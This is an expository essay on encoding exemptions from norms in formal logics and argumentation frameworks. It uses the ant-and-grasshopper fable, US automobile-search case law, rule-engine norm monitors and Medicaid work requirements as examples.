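Competition between exceptions is harder to encode when the village can support more than one. Attacks hold between pairs of arguments, so they can easily encode that the village cannot support both a bard and a priest, but not directly that it can support any two of a bard, a priest and a builder, but not all three.

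### What justifies the norms and the exemptions

The frameworks compute what follows from N1 and its exceptions, but someone has to justify adopting them. Bench-Capon and Modgil justify N1 with Rawls's difference principle. People behind the veil of ignorance, who do not know which position they will occupy, choose the option in which the worst-off person does best.

They first try the principle on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The worst-off player gets the most when both cooperate, so the principle recommends cooperation, although each player would do better by defecting whatever the other did. In the fable, both villagers survive even if only one works and shares, but the worker then gives up the spare unit. When both work, both keep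 their feast, so the principle supports N1.

These cases all assume that everyone can work. Villagers who cannot are the worst off, and they starve unless the village exempts and feeds them, so the difference principle supports doing both. The principle is less decisive about exempting a bard. The exemption reduces the village's surplus by two units and nobody dies, so the worst-off villager loses part of a feast and gains some songs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the villagers value songs.

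For the ranking of values, Bench-Capon and Modgil turn to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who arranged human needs in five levels:

1. Physical needs, such as food and sleep
2. Safety, including law and order
3. Love and belonging
4. Esteem, including status and mastery
5. Self-actualization, or realising one's potential

They give priority to the lower levels of Maslow's hierarchy. Food is at level 1 and they place the pleasure of play at level 5, so an argument from the hierarchy, *Maslow*, attacks *Pleasure first*. The only preferred extension is then {*Work*, *Life first*, *Maslow*}, which gives them N1. This result depends on how the modeller assigns the levels. A sick adult's rest is arguably a level 1 need, like sleep, and in that case the hierarchy gives no reason to prefer work.

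N2 is harder to justify. The ant's feast meets a level 3 need, because feasts bring the community together, while the grasshopper needs food to live. If the hierarchy compared needs across people, the ant would have to give. Bench-Capon and Modgil instead consider only the ant's needs. Feasting and helping a friend both meet level 3 needs, but the ant also has a level 2 need for order, which requires people to punish violations, so it refuses.

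That reasoning fits badly with the veil of ignorance, because the ant would have to consider that it might be the grasshopper. It also fails to support the duty to feed those exempt from work. A child who did not work has violated no norm, so refusing to feed the child does not promote order. The ant then has only feasting to weigh against compassion, and both are at level 3. To derive the duty, the modeller has to count the child's own need for food, as under Rawls's principle.

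### Why societies differ, and who chooses the ranking

Maslow's needs are supposed to be the same for everyone, so they may help to explain why most societies expect people to earn their living, but they cannot explain why one society exempts poets and another exempts soldiers. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept this. Most of the exemptions they list meet level 3 needs for the community, and often level 4 needs for the person who holds the role. A feast and an evening with a bard are both at level 3, so the hierarchy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

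The exceptions a society makes to its norms may indicate what it values. Athens supported poets and philosophers, while Sparta supported a large military class. A society with a strong collective life will value a bard more than an individualistic society will. But a modeller who infers from Sparta's exemption of soldiers that it valued war cannot then use that value to explain the exemption, because the argument would be circular. Independent evidence, such as what Spartans praised or spent money on, would avoid this problem.

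The hierarchy does make one useful prediction, which is that a village following it would send its bards to the fields before it stopped feeding the sick. When the harvest is large, exempting a bard from farm work leaves less food for the feast, and the choice is between needs at the same level. After a failed harvest, the same exemption could mean that someone dies.

Even the ranking of life above pleasure is open to dispute. Bench-Capon and Modgil admit that a community of pleasure-seekers might prefer a short, merry life, and they see no moral reason to prefer a long and tedious one.

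The 2017 paper considers several sources for a ranking of values. Court decisions often reveal how judges rank them, and these rankings change over time. People also learn rankings from stories, but justice ranks above mercy in the fable and below it in the parable of the Prodigal Son, so a modeller would still have to choose a story. If designers give every agent the same ranking, they impose their own moral views. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that some diversity may be welcome, because agents with different values can fill different roles.

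Powerful people can also choose a ranking that suits them. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's feudal version of the village, culture ranks above ordinary pleasure, and only landowners have the leisure to produce it. Under this ranking, the landowners are exempt and everyone else must feed them. Another value, deference, gives the workers a reason to accept the arrangement. The value-based framework would compute the right answer for this ranking without showing that anything was wrong with the ranking itself. The veil of ignorance is supposed to rule out such rankings.

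An extended framework at least lets agents argue about the ranking. In an example from Modgil and Bench-Capon, the BBC forecasts sun and CNN forecasts rain. One person considers the BBC more trustworthy. Another cites statistics showing that CNN is more accurate, and adds that statistics are a better guide than instinct. This last argument makes the preference for CNN prevail, so the rain forecast is accepted. Villagers could debate *Life first* and *Pleasure first* in the same way. Listing every possible ranking in advance is practical only for a few values, since the feudal village's seven values already allow 5,040 rankings.

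### The automobile exception

Bench-Capon and Modgil test their method on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The argument for a search is based on law enforcement, and the argument against it is based on privacy. The table shows what the Amendment and the later cases add. It mostly follows Bench-Capon and Modgil, but the last two rows are based on the court's opinions.

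| Source | Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | People have a right to privacy | Searching |
| Fourth Amendment | The police have a warrant | The Amendment's attack on searching |
| *Carroll* (1925) | The police are searching a car, which could drive away | The Amendment's attack on searching |
| *Coolidge* (1971) | The police could have obtained a warrant | The automobile exception |
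| *Opperman* (1976) | People expect less privacy in a car | *Coolidge*'s attack on the exception |
| *Coolidge* (1971) | The car was on private land | The argument from lower privacy |
| *Chadwick* (1977) and *Sanders* (1979) | The police suspected only the luggage | The argument from lower privacy |
| *Carney* (1985) | The motor home was in use as a vehicle | The argument that a motor home is as private as a house |
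| *Acevedo* (1991) | One rule covers all containers in cars | The luggage argument |

In *Carroll v. United States*, Prohibition agents found whiskey in a car's upholstery. The Supreme Court allowed the search without a warrant because the agents had probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the car could have left the area before they could get one. This automobile exception, like the sick adult's exemption, attacks the norm's attack and leaves the norm in place. The police may still ask for a warrant.

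*Carroll* left open whether the exception applies when the police have time to get a warrant. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire*, the car was in the suspect's driveway and the suspect was in custody. The court held that the exception did not apply, and Justice Stewart wrote that "the word 'automobile' is not a talisman". Yet in other cases the court allowed searches of one car in a commercial garage and another at a police station. Bench-Capon and Modgil explain these results with the argument from *South Dakota v. Opperman* that drivers expect less privacy because police routinely stop and inspect cars.

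The framework reproduces both results. For the car in the garage, the argument from lower privacy cancels the attack from "the police could have obtained a warrant", so the exception holds and the police may search. In *Coolidge*, private land defeats the argument from lower privacy. The attack on the exception then succeeds, so the exception fails and the Amendment defeats the argument for searching.

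Bench-Capon and Modgil's version gives the right verdict on the police station search in *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), but for a reason that the U.S. Supreme Court adopted elsewhere. According to the court's later decision in *California v. Acevedo* (1991), *Chambers* held that if the police could have searched the car when they stopped it, they could also search it later. To encode this, the modeller would add an argument that the time of the stop is what matters, and have it attack "the police could have obtained a warrant".

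Luggage complicated the automobile exception. In *United States v. Chadwick*, agents searched a double-locked footlocker after its owners lifted it into a car, and in *Arkansas v. Sanders*, police searched a suitcase in the boot of a taxi. Both searches needed a warrant because people expect more privacy in their luggage than in their cars. *United States v. Ross* (1982) then allowed police who had probable cause to search a whole car to open the containers they found in it. After *Ross*, the luggage argument applied only when police suspected just the container.

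*California v. Carney* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned agents' search of a motor home in a San Diego car park. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that its owner could expect much more privacy there than in a piece of luggage. The majority replied that the motor home was mobile, licensed for the road and apparently being used as a vehicle. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave Stevens's argument out of their diagram because it lost. It would be better to keep it, along with the argument that defeated it, because the court expressly left open the case of a motor home used as a residence, for instance one raised on blocks or connected to utilities. The majority's reply would fail for such a motor home, and Stevens's argument would no longer be defeated.

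After *Acevedo*, the luggage argument no longer applies to containers in cars. Police had probable cause to think that a paper bag contained marijuana, and they watched a man put it in the boot of his car. The court ruled that they could open the bag without a warrant. In a footnote, Bench-Capon and Modgil read the case as holding that suspicious luggage gives police probable cause to search the whole car. But the court said that the police had no probable cause to search the rest of the car, and that such a search would have been unreasonable. The model therefore needs separate actions for opening the bag and searching the rest of the car, with the exception covering only the first.

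The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Collins v. Virginia* (2018) affects the argument about private land. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court finds exception in automobile search precedent* recounts that a police officer looked under the tarp of a motorcycle parked beside a house. The court held that the automobile exception does not allow police to enter the area around a home to search a vehicle there. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's diagram, private land attacks only the argument from lower privacy, which applies when the police had time to get a warrant. If they had no time, they could search under the diagram. Under *Collins*, an argument that the vehicle is beside a home has to attack the automobile exception itself.

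Bench-Capon and Modgil count it as an advantage that the Amendment stays in force throughout and nobody who relies on an exception violates it. But an accepted norm may have little effect. In *Acevedo*, Justice Scalia cited a 1985 list of nearly 20 exceptions to the warrant requirement and called the requirement "so riddled with exceptions that it was basically unrecognizable". The Amendment would still be in every preferred extension of a framework with all of these exceptions. The modeller would have to count the searches the Amendment prevents to find out how much protection it still gives.

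## Exceptions as rules with priorities

An argumentation framework can show why N1 binds the grasshopper and not the sick adult, but the modeller has to write the arguments for each villager. With a rule-based framework, the modeller writes the norms once and ranks the ones that conflict. A program can then use the facts about any villager to determine whether that villager must work.

### Four ways to write one exemption

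The table shows four ways to exempt the sick from N1. O marks an obligation, P marks a permission, and ¬ means "not".

| Encoding | Rules | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Negative condition | villager, ¬sick ⇒ O work | A villager who is not sick must work |
| Unproved exception | villager, not sick ⇒ O work | A villager must work unless something proves the villager sick |
| Defeater | villager ⇒ O work; sick ⇝ ¬work | A villager must work, but sickness blocks that conclusion |
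| Permissive rule | villager ⇒ O work; sick ⇒ P ¬work | A villager must work, but the sick may stay away, and the second rule outranks the first |

The first two differ only in their kind of negation. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, call the two kinds strong negation (¬sick) and default negation ("not sick"). Only strong negation requires proof that the villager is well. Default negation also fits the village's counts-as rules, because the modeller can write "not exempt" in N1 and let those rules specify the grounds for exemption.

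The last two encodings leave N1 itself alone and add a competing rule, so the program needs a way to decide which rule wins.

### How a program proves a duty

Defeasible deontic logic is defeasible logic with obligations and permissions added. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, describe the parts of the underlying logic:

- **Facts** are statements that nobody disputes, such as "this villager is sick".
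- **Strict rules** have conclusions that hold whenever their conditions do. "Anyone under twelve is a child" could be one.
- **Defeasible rules** have conclusions that normally hold, unless there is contrary evidence.
- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- The **priority relation** lists pairs of rules and states which of the two is stronger.

N1 has to be a defeasible rule. If it were strict, every villager would have to work and no exemption could ever take effect.

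Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, set out how such a logic handles permissions. To prove that a villager must work, a program goes through three steps:

1. Find a rule that obliges the villager to work and whose conditions all hold.
2. Collect every rule against working whose conditions hold. These may be obligations, permissions or defeaters.
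3. For each opposing rule, look for a stronger rule in favour of working whose conditions hold. Only an obligation can overcome a permission or a defeater.

If any opposing rule survives the third step, the villager has no duty to work.

To prove a strong permission not to work, the program needs a permissive rule whose conditions hold. For every applicable duty to work, it must also find a stronger rule that supports not working. Permissions to work do not matter, because a villager may be permitted both to work and not to work.

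In this version of the logic, a condition like "sick" holds only if it is among the facts, so another program has to turn the healer's signature into the fact that the villager is sick. The rules must conflict in form as well as in meaning. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a ban on proceeding at a red light and a permission to turn right at one when it is safe. A driver would understand that the permission is an exception to the ban, but a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. Similarly, a permission to "rest" would have no effect on a duty to "work" unless another rule connected the two, which is why the rules above use ¬work.

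### Four villagers

Suppose the village has three rules:

- R1: villager ⇒ O work
- R2: sick ⇒ P ¬work
- R3: sick, emergency ⇒ O work

R2 outranks R1, and R3 outranks R2. An emergency might be a storm that will flatten the crop unless everyone helps harvest it.

For a healthy villager, R1 applies. The only rule on the other side is R2, and its condition fails, so the villager must work.

For a sick villager, R1 and R2 both apply. R1 does not outrank R2, and R3 applies only in an emergency. R2 therefore remains after the third step, and there is no duty to work. The permission succeeds because R2 applies and outranks R1, the only duty that applies.

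If a villager is sick during an emergency, all three rules apply. R3 outranks R2, so the villager must work. The permission fails because nothing outranks R3. R3 does not need to outrank R1, because rules with the same conclusion act as a team. The program can start from R1 in the first step and use R3 in the third.

The fourth villager's health is unknown. "Sick" is not among the facts, so R2 fails and the villager must work.

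| Villager | Duty to work | Strong permission not to work |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | No |
| Sick | No | Yes |
| Sick in an emergency | Yes | No |
| Health unknown | Yes | No |

If the modeller forgets to rank R3 above R2, the third row changes. R2 blocks the duty and R3 blocks the permission, so the sick villager in an emergency has neither.

### Where the four encodings differ

All four encodings free a sick villager from N1 when there is no emergency. The differences appear in other columns.

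| Encoding | Strong permission for the sick | Duty if health is unknown | Must R3 outrank the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative condition | No | No | No |
| Unproved exception | No | Yes | No |
| Defeater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permissive rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When health is unknown, the negative condition gives a different result from the other encodings. With three grounds of exemption, the village would have to prove that none of them applies before it could demand work. The first two encodings do have the advantage that R3 can be added as a separate duty without any ranking.

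Whether the sick have a strong permission may look like a technicality, but it can decide whether they eat. Suppose the village adds a rule that it must feed anyone who has permission not to work:

- R4: P ¬work ⇒ O feed

In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, a condition of this kind holds only if the program has derived the permission from an explicit permissive norm. If the exception is written as a permissive rule, R4 applies and the sick adult gets food. If it is written as a defeater, N1 no longer binds the sick adult, but R4 never applies and nobody has to feed them.

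The modeller could instead make R4 apply to agents who have no duty to work. The sick would then get food under any of the four encodings. But under the negative condition, a healthy idler whose health nobody had recorded would also get food.

An opposing rule blocks a duty unless something stronger overcomes it, so R2 frees the sick from N1 even if the modeller leaves R1 and R2 unranked. Ranking R2 over R1 adds only the strong permission. An unranked permissive rule therefore behaves just like a defeater.

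Governatori and colleagues also show that defeaters can grant strong permissions if they are counted among the permissive rules. A defeater then grants a strong permission if it outranks the duty it blocks. Neufeld writes strong permissions as defeaters, which is enough because the program only has to determine whether an action is forbidden. Using defeaters this way requires more care in a village with a rule like R4.

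An obligation is a poor way to encode an exception that only permits an act. Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If the modeller writes the exception as a duty to turn and ranks it above the ban, every driver who reaches such a sign must make a U-turn.

### Weak and strong permission

An act is weakly permitted in this logic if the program can show that there is no duty to refrain from it. Strong permission implies weak permission, but not the reverse. If the facts are consistent and the priorities contain no cycle, no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

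A duty to work implies only a weak permission to work. If the village lends scythes to "anyone with permission to work", the healthy farmers do not qualify, even though they are obliged to work, because no norm explicitly permits it.

Weak permissions can also arise without anyone deciding to grant them. Governatori and colleagues describe a park where one rule bans vehicles and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has ranked the rules, they block each other, and the driver has weak permission both to enter and to stay out. A modeller who finds an unexpected weak permission should check for a missing priority.

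The logic can also express a duty and its penalty in one rule, such as "a villager must work, or failing that pay a fine". The fine is due only if the villager has a duty to work and has not fulfilled it. A sick villager has no duty to work, so the exemption cancels the fine without a further rule, as it should for contrary-to-duty rules in general. But the program treats the duty as unfulfilled unless the facts record that the villager worked, so a villager whose work went unrecorded would still owe the fine.

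Permissions can form a sequence too, in which a later one takes effect only if the earlier ones fail. If the village can spare one worker and prefers to spare a bard rather than a priest, it can permit the bard to stay out of the fields and, if that permission fails, the priest. The bard's permission fails if, for example, another rule obliges the bard to work and no rule outranks it. Governatori and colleagues model American copyright law the same way, since a copyright owner may recover actual damages or choose statutory damages instead.

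All of this can be computed quickly. The program removes proved conditions from the rules, deletes rules that can no longer apply, and repeats until nothing changes. Because each step shrinks the set of rules, the total time grows only in proportion to the set's original size, which Governatori and colleagues define as the number of rules plus the number of times a basic statement occurs in them. R1 to R3 have a size of ten, apart from the facts, so separate copies for ten villagers have a size of 100. The corresponding transition system allowed about 7.5 quintillion combinations. This comparison somewhat overstates the rules' advantage, because they determine only what the norms require in one situation, not what happens next.

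Checking whether a conclusion would survive new facts is much harder. Di Florio and colleagues call an explanation stable if no further facts can overturn it, and prove that checking for stability is co-NP-complete. In the village, the duty of a villager known to be healthy is stable. If the villager's health is unknown, the duty is unstable because evidence of illness would end it. A sick villager's exemption is also unstable because an emergency would end it.

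### The same exemption in answer set programming

The template that Hatschka and colleagues give for obligations with exceptions uses weak constraints, which the program may break at a cost. For N1 it becomes:

`:~ -O(work), not sick. [1:2]`

This constraint adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 to any answer set in which the villager has no duty to work and nothing shows that the villager is sick. A general constraint adds a penalty of 1 at level 1 for each obligation, to keep the program from generating unnecessary duties. The solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest penalties, giving priority to higher levels. For the emergency, the modeller adds a second constraint at level 2 that penalises the absence of a duty when the villager is sick and there is an emergency.

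| Villager | Penalty without a duty | Penalty with a duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, or health unknown | 1 at level 2 | 1 at level 1 | Must work |
| Sick | None | 1 at level 1 | No duty |
| Sick in an emergency | 1 at level 2 | 1 at level 1 | Must work |

The results match those of R1 to R3, but because the exemption is only a condition in N1, the sick have no strong permission.

Levels work like priorities between duties, while weights within a level can add up. Suppose the constable can either patrol or help three families with their harvest, and the village thinks helping all three matters as much as patrolling. The modeller gives each duty to help a weight of 1 and the duty to patrol a weight of 3. Patrolling then outweighs helping one or two families and ties with helping all three. Defeasible deontic logic cannot express this, because a rule that outranks each of several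 others defeats them all, however many there are.

The method can also rank norms that nobody meant to compare. Hatschka and colleagues give the lowest level to every obligation that outranks no other, set those aside, and repeat one level up. Suppose the village ranks N1 above a norm about singing and has not compared either with a norm about mending fences. The singing and fence norms both get the lowest level, so N1 ends up above the fence norm too.

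The encoding rules out any answer set in which someone has a duty and does not fulfil it. If the facts state that the grasshopper did not work, his duty to work disappears from the answer sets, just as the sick adult's does. The only difference is that the grasshopper's answer sets carry a penalty at level 2, so a modeller who looks only at the list of duties will miss the violation. In defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, the grasshopper's duty remains in the results alongside the fact that he did not work.

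Gupta and colleagues use hard constraints instead, which no answer set may break. Their version of N1 would be:

`:- not work, not sick.`

With this rule, the grasshopper's idle summer leaves no answer set. To represent violations, they let the breach cancel the constraint, much as illness does. Exemptions and violations then work the same way, so the modeller has to give the two conditions different names to keep them apart. Permissions are more troublesome, because they translate "the sick may rest" as a rule that excludes every answer set which states that a sick villager does not rest. Recording that a sick villager chose to work would leave no answer set, so the permission behaves like a duty to rest. It is safer to write the exemption as a condition that cancels N1.

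Answer set programming is not generally guaranteed to run in linear time, but it can be fast in practice. Hatschka and colleagues compared their encoding with a supervisor based on defeasible deontic logic, using a version of Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the average running time was 6.7 seconds for their encoding and 10.1 seconds for the supervisor. Running time did not change noticeably when they added an exception that allowed Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts after eating a first ghost. They warn that complicated sets of norms can lead to large programs. Duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, are also awkward to encode because many actions can break them indirectly.

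### The same exemption in input/output logic

Input/output logic writes each norm as a condition paired with what is obligatory when the condition holds. The facts are the input and the duties are the output. N1 becomes (⊤, work), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) describes several operators for deriving the output, one of which reasons by cases. Suppose the healthy must work and the sick must see the healer. For a villager whose health is unknown, the simplest operator yields no duty. Reasoning by cases yields a duty to work or see the healer, since the villager is either healthy or sick. This partly fixes the weakness of the negative condition.

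When norms conflict, the constrained version of the logic uses the largest sets of norms whose outputs are consistent. For a sick villager, N1 conflicts with the pair (sick, ¬work), so there are two such sets, each containing one norm. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets support, and so derives no duty either to work or not to work. A bold reasoner accepts everything that either set supports, and so derives both duties. If the modeller ranks (sick, ¬work) above N1, only the duty not to work remains. This result is N3, which bans the sick from working rather than exempting them from the duty to work.

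Adding the emergency rule shows that a ranking of individual norms may not be enough, because the village also has to decide how to compare sets of norms. There are now two consistent sets: one contains N1 and the emergency rule, and the other contains only the rule for the sick. If the modeller compares the strongest norm in each set, the first set wins and the sick must work. If the modeller compares the weakest norms, the second set wins because it does not contain N1.

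To express an exemption, a modeller must store permissions separately from obligations. Governatori and colleagues report a definition of exemption taken from Stolpe's theory of derogation. Roughly, an agent is exempt from a duty if the code's obligations imply the duty, but no longer imply it once we remove what conflicts with an explicit permission. N1 implies that the sick must work. The permission for the sick removes that duty, so they are exempt, while the healthy must still work. A visitor to whom N1 never applied is not exempt under this definition, because there was no duty to remove.

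They also describe dynamic permission, under which an act is permitted if banning it would commit the code to banning something explicitly permitted. This definition fails for N1 as it stands, because the code is already committed to forbidding the sick to stay away from work, which it explicitly permits. Every act would therefore count as dynamically permitted. The modeller has to resolve this conflict first.

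Requiring the output to be consistent with the facts can hide violations here too. Given that the grasshopper was idle, the program drops N1 and lists only what he should do now. To detect the violation, the modeller has to run the program without that requirement and compare its output with what the grasshopper did.

Steen's program produces a complete description of an agent's duties, so the agent does not have to guess which duties to ask about. For the constrained version, the program may have to test every subset of the norms, which is about a million subsets for twenty norms. Defeasible deontic logic needs less computation if the village has many norms and its rules are simple enough to write as lists of conditions.

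### Choosing the priorities

None of these systems can determine which rule should take priority. Lawyers use three traditional principles: the specific rule prevails over the general one, the later over the earlier, and the rule of a higher authority over that of a lower one. The modeller can also set the priority between individual pairs of rules by hand.

Specificity is the easiest principle to automate, because a program can check whether one rule's condition entails the other's. R3 is more specific than R2, but R2's condition, "sick", does not entail R1's, "villager", so R2 should read "villager, sick" before a program compares the two. Specificity also limits how far an exception reaches. In Parent's version of the asparagus example, diners who have to eat asparagus with their fingers must still put their napkins on their laps. Likewise, a sick villager who need not work must still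 keep promises.

Sometimes neither of two conflicting rules is more specific than the other. Di Florio and colleagues model a law that forbids people from doing credit business if they have no licence or are insolvent. Holding a licence does not entail being insolvent, or vice versa, so specificity does not determine which rule applies to an insolvent licence holder. They rank the ban above the licence by hand, so the insolvent licence holder may not do credit business.

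Applying the other two principles requires information that the rules do not contain. The modeller has to store each norm's date and the authority that issued it, and check whether that authority had the power to override the other norm.

The principles can also conflict. Suppose R1 is an order from the lord of the manor and R2 is a decision of the village council. R2 is more specific, but R1 comes from a higher authority. The table shows what follows for a sick villager when there is no emergency.

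| Priorities | Duty to work | Strong permission not to work |
|---|---|---|
| Specific over general: R2 outranks R1 | No | Yes |
| Higher over lower: R1 outranks R2 | Yes | No |
| No ranking | No | No |
| Both rankings at once | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a contradiction, since the villager must work and has permission not to, so the logic requires priorities without circles. A program that generates priorities from several principles should check for circles before it derives anything. Leaving out the ranking avoids the contradiction, but the villager then escapes the lord's order only because the conflict is unresolved, and has no permission that would trigger R4.

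The village therefore needs an order among the principles. Lawyers usually put authority first, so the council's exemption would fail unless the lord had left such details to the council. A traditional maxim favours an earlier specific rule over a later general one, while *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* favours the later general rule. Given the same two norms, the village's choice of policy determines whether the sick stay at home or go to the fields, so the modeller should record that choice.

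## Applying exemptions while agents act

A ranked set of rules can determine what a villager must do from the facts at one moment. But the facts change over a summer as farmers fall ill and recover, and news of an illness may arrive weeks late. A monitor is a program that receives events as they happen and records who has fulfilled or violated a norm. It has to apply each exemption at the right moment and handle facts that nobody has reported.

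### What triggers an exception

*A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) describes T-NORM, a language for norms with deadlines. In one of its examples, anyone who drives into Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Entering the area activates the norm, and the monitor then records that the vehicle's owner must pay by a certain time. Payment is the regulated action, the act that the norm requires or forbids.

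Two other examples are prohibitions. Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release, and people who test positive for Covid-19 may not leave the house for 15 days. Each of the three norms has an exception with a different kind of trigger.

| Exception | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances need not pay | The entry, which would activate the norm | No debt arises |
| School teachers may borrow any DVD | The loan, which is the regulated action | The ban stands, but this loan does not violate it |
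| Anyone may leave a burning house | The fire, a separate event | Leaving does not violate a quarantine already in force |

These triggers are not interchangeable. The ban on lending a DVD begins when the DVD is released. At that point there is no borrower whose occupation the monitor could check, so it can apply the teachers' exception only when a loan occurs. The monitor also could not suspend the ban, as a fire suspends a quarantine, because a single record of the ban covers every library user and suspending it would let everyone borrow the DVD.

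If the modeller wrote the ambulance exception like the teachers' exception, only the regulated action, payment, would trigger it. If an ambulance never paid, the exception would not apply, and the monitor would record a violation after 24 hours. An exemption from a duty to act therefore has to take effect either when the duty would arise or through a separate event later.

The village example needs all three kinds of exemption. N1 becomes active when summer begins, and a child's exemption can apply at that moment. A farmer who falls ill in July already has a duty to work, so the farmer's exemption needs a separate trigger, as in the fire example. N2 forbids giving food to people who did not work, and its exception depends on who receives the food, much as the library's exception depends on who borrows the DVD.

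Fornara and colleagues do not describe how a suspension ends. Unless the modeller adds a rule that restores the duty on recovery, a farmer who has a fever for two days in July would stay excused for the rest of the summer.

### From a norm to production rules

To run a norm, T-NORM translates it into production rules. These are if-then rules that a program called a rule engine applies to a store of facts. The Milan norm becomes three rules, given here in simplified form:

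1. If a vehicle enters during charging hours and no exception covers the entry, create a debt of 6 euros for the owner, due in 24 hours.
2. If someone pays before the deadline and no exception covers the debt, record that the owner has fulfilled the norm.
3. If the deadline passes, the debt is unpaid and no exception covers it, record a violation.

The exception adds one more rule:

4. If the vehicle is an ambulance, record that an exception covers the entry.

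Suppose an ambulance enters at 10 a.m. on Monday. The conditions of rules 1 and 4 both hold, but rule 4 has a higher priority, so the engine fires it first. Rule 1 then no longer applies because an exception covers the entry. No debt arises, so rules 2 and 3 do not fire.

If rule 1 fired first, it would create the debt, and rule 4 would come too late to cancel it. Rule 3 checks for exceptions to the debt but not to the entry, so at 10 a.m. on Tuesday it would record a violation. In defeasible logic, a program compares all the competing rules before it draws a conclusion. Here the order of firing resolves conflicts between rules, so a mistake in the order produces a wrong verdict.

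A fire normally starts before anyone runs from it, so the quarantine exception will usually be in place by then. But if the monitor receives both events in one batch, that exception also has to be applied before the norm.

Exceptions to exceptions have even higher priority. Suppose Milan decides that ambulances on private errands must pay. A fifth rule records that the ambulance exception does not cover such trips, and rule 4 gets a condition that no such record exists. For an ambulance on its way to a football match, the engine fires the fifth rule first, which blocks rule 4, and then rule 1 creates the debt. Modellers can nest exceptions this way to any depth.

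Before the engine runs, another program uses a formal vocabulary to work out what each event implies. If selling a product and giving it away both count as transferring it, a permission to transfer the product covers both. The same step can connect a permission to "rest" with a duty to "work" if the modeller has defined resting as a way of not working.

Fornara and colleagues translated their example norms by hand, then tested the method with a prototype. They left to later work the question of who is responsible for the acts of minors and people with mental impairments. A village with an exempt child would have to settle that question.

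### Why the exceptions stay outside the norm

Fornara and colleagues advise against adding "and the vehicle is not an ambulance" to rule 1, because this changes a norm already in force, possibly while agents are reasoning about it. With separate exceptions, a village council can exempt carers in June without reissuing N1. Agents still have to look up the exceptions, since a carer who reads only N1 will keep working.

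One drawback of T-NORM is that it has no free-standing permissions, only exceptions to particular prohibitions and obligations. King Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays would therefore have no effect on his minister's later ban until someone added it to that ban as an exception.

Rule 4 records that an exception covered the entry. A similar record for N1 could trigger the duty to feed exempt villagers in winter.

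### When nobody has recorded the facts

T-NORM relies on default negation, so an ambulance missing from the vehicle register incurs the charge, and a farmer whose illness nobody reported violates N1.

*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) presents eFLINT, a norm language that lets the modeller choose how to treat missing facts. If a type of fact is closed, an unrecorded fact of that type counts as false. If it is open, the unrecorded fact is unknown, and when a verdict depends on it, the program stops, reports which fact is missing, and continues once someone supplies the answer.

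Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using open types for facts that the rules do not change. In the village, "sick" would be open, and "exempt", which the program derives from other facts, would be closed. An answer supplied for an open type holds only for the step that required it. This suits illness, since a farmer who was ill in July may be well in August. A newer version of eFLINT runs faster in almost all of their tests but cannot yet pause to request missing facts.

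Stopping to ask for evidence does not help if nobody answers. Suppose ten villagers, four ill and six healthy, were idle all summer, and the village has no record of their health. When the village asks for evidence, three of the ill villagers prove their illness, the fourth never replies, and one healthy villager obtains a false certificate.

| Policy | Ill villagers held in violation | Healthy villagers exempted |
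|---|---|---|
| Presume duty | 4 | 0 |
| Presume exemption | 0 | 6 |
| Ask, and presume duty without proof | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, and presume exemption without a reply | 0 | 6 |

In the last row, asking achieves nothing because the healthy villagers do best by staying silent. Asking works only if silence counts against people, and it will then also count against some villagers who are ill but stay silent.

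Under Arkansas's 2018 work requirement, Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 had to work 80 hours a month or qualify for an exemption. They also had to report online every month, and failing to report counted as failing to comply. Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults by telephone. Before the policy began, nearly 97% of those in the age group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Yet only about half of those the state had told to report were doing so regularly. The most common reason for not reporting regularly was that people believed they did not meet the requirement, but all 22 who gave that reason did meet it.

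The share of the age group without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, while Sommers and colleagues found no significant change in employment. Only 14% of the people they contacted completed the survey, and the compliance figures are self-reported. Even so, modest errors could not explain the gap between 97% and half.

Nebraska, which introduced its requirement in May 2026, makes it easier to comply. The state first searches its databases, which could confirm 8 in 10 enrollees, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. The others have 30 days to return a form on which they can declare that they qualify, according to TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses*. They don't need supporting documents until 2028.

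Even with these measures, 533 adults, or 7% of those renewing, lost their insurance. Of these losses, 92% were for procedural reasons, and CBS News reports that many people had not replied to the state. Some of them may have known that they did not qualify, so these figures do not show how many losses were mistakes. But a man in treatment for kidney cancer told Human Rights Watch (*US*, 2026) that he lost his insurance for not working, although he was too ill to work.

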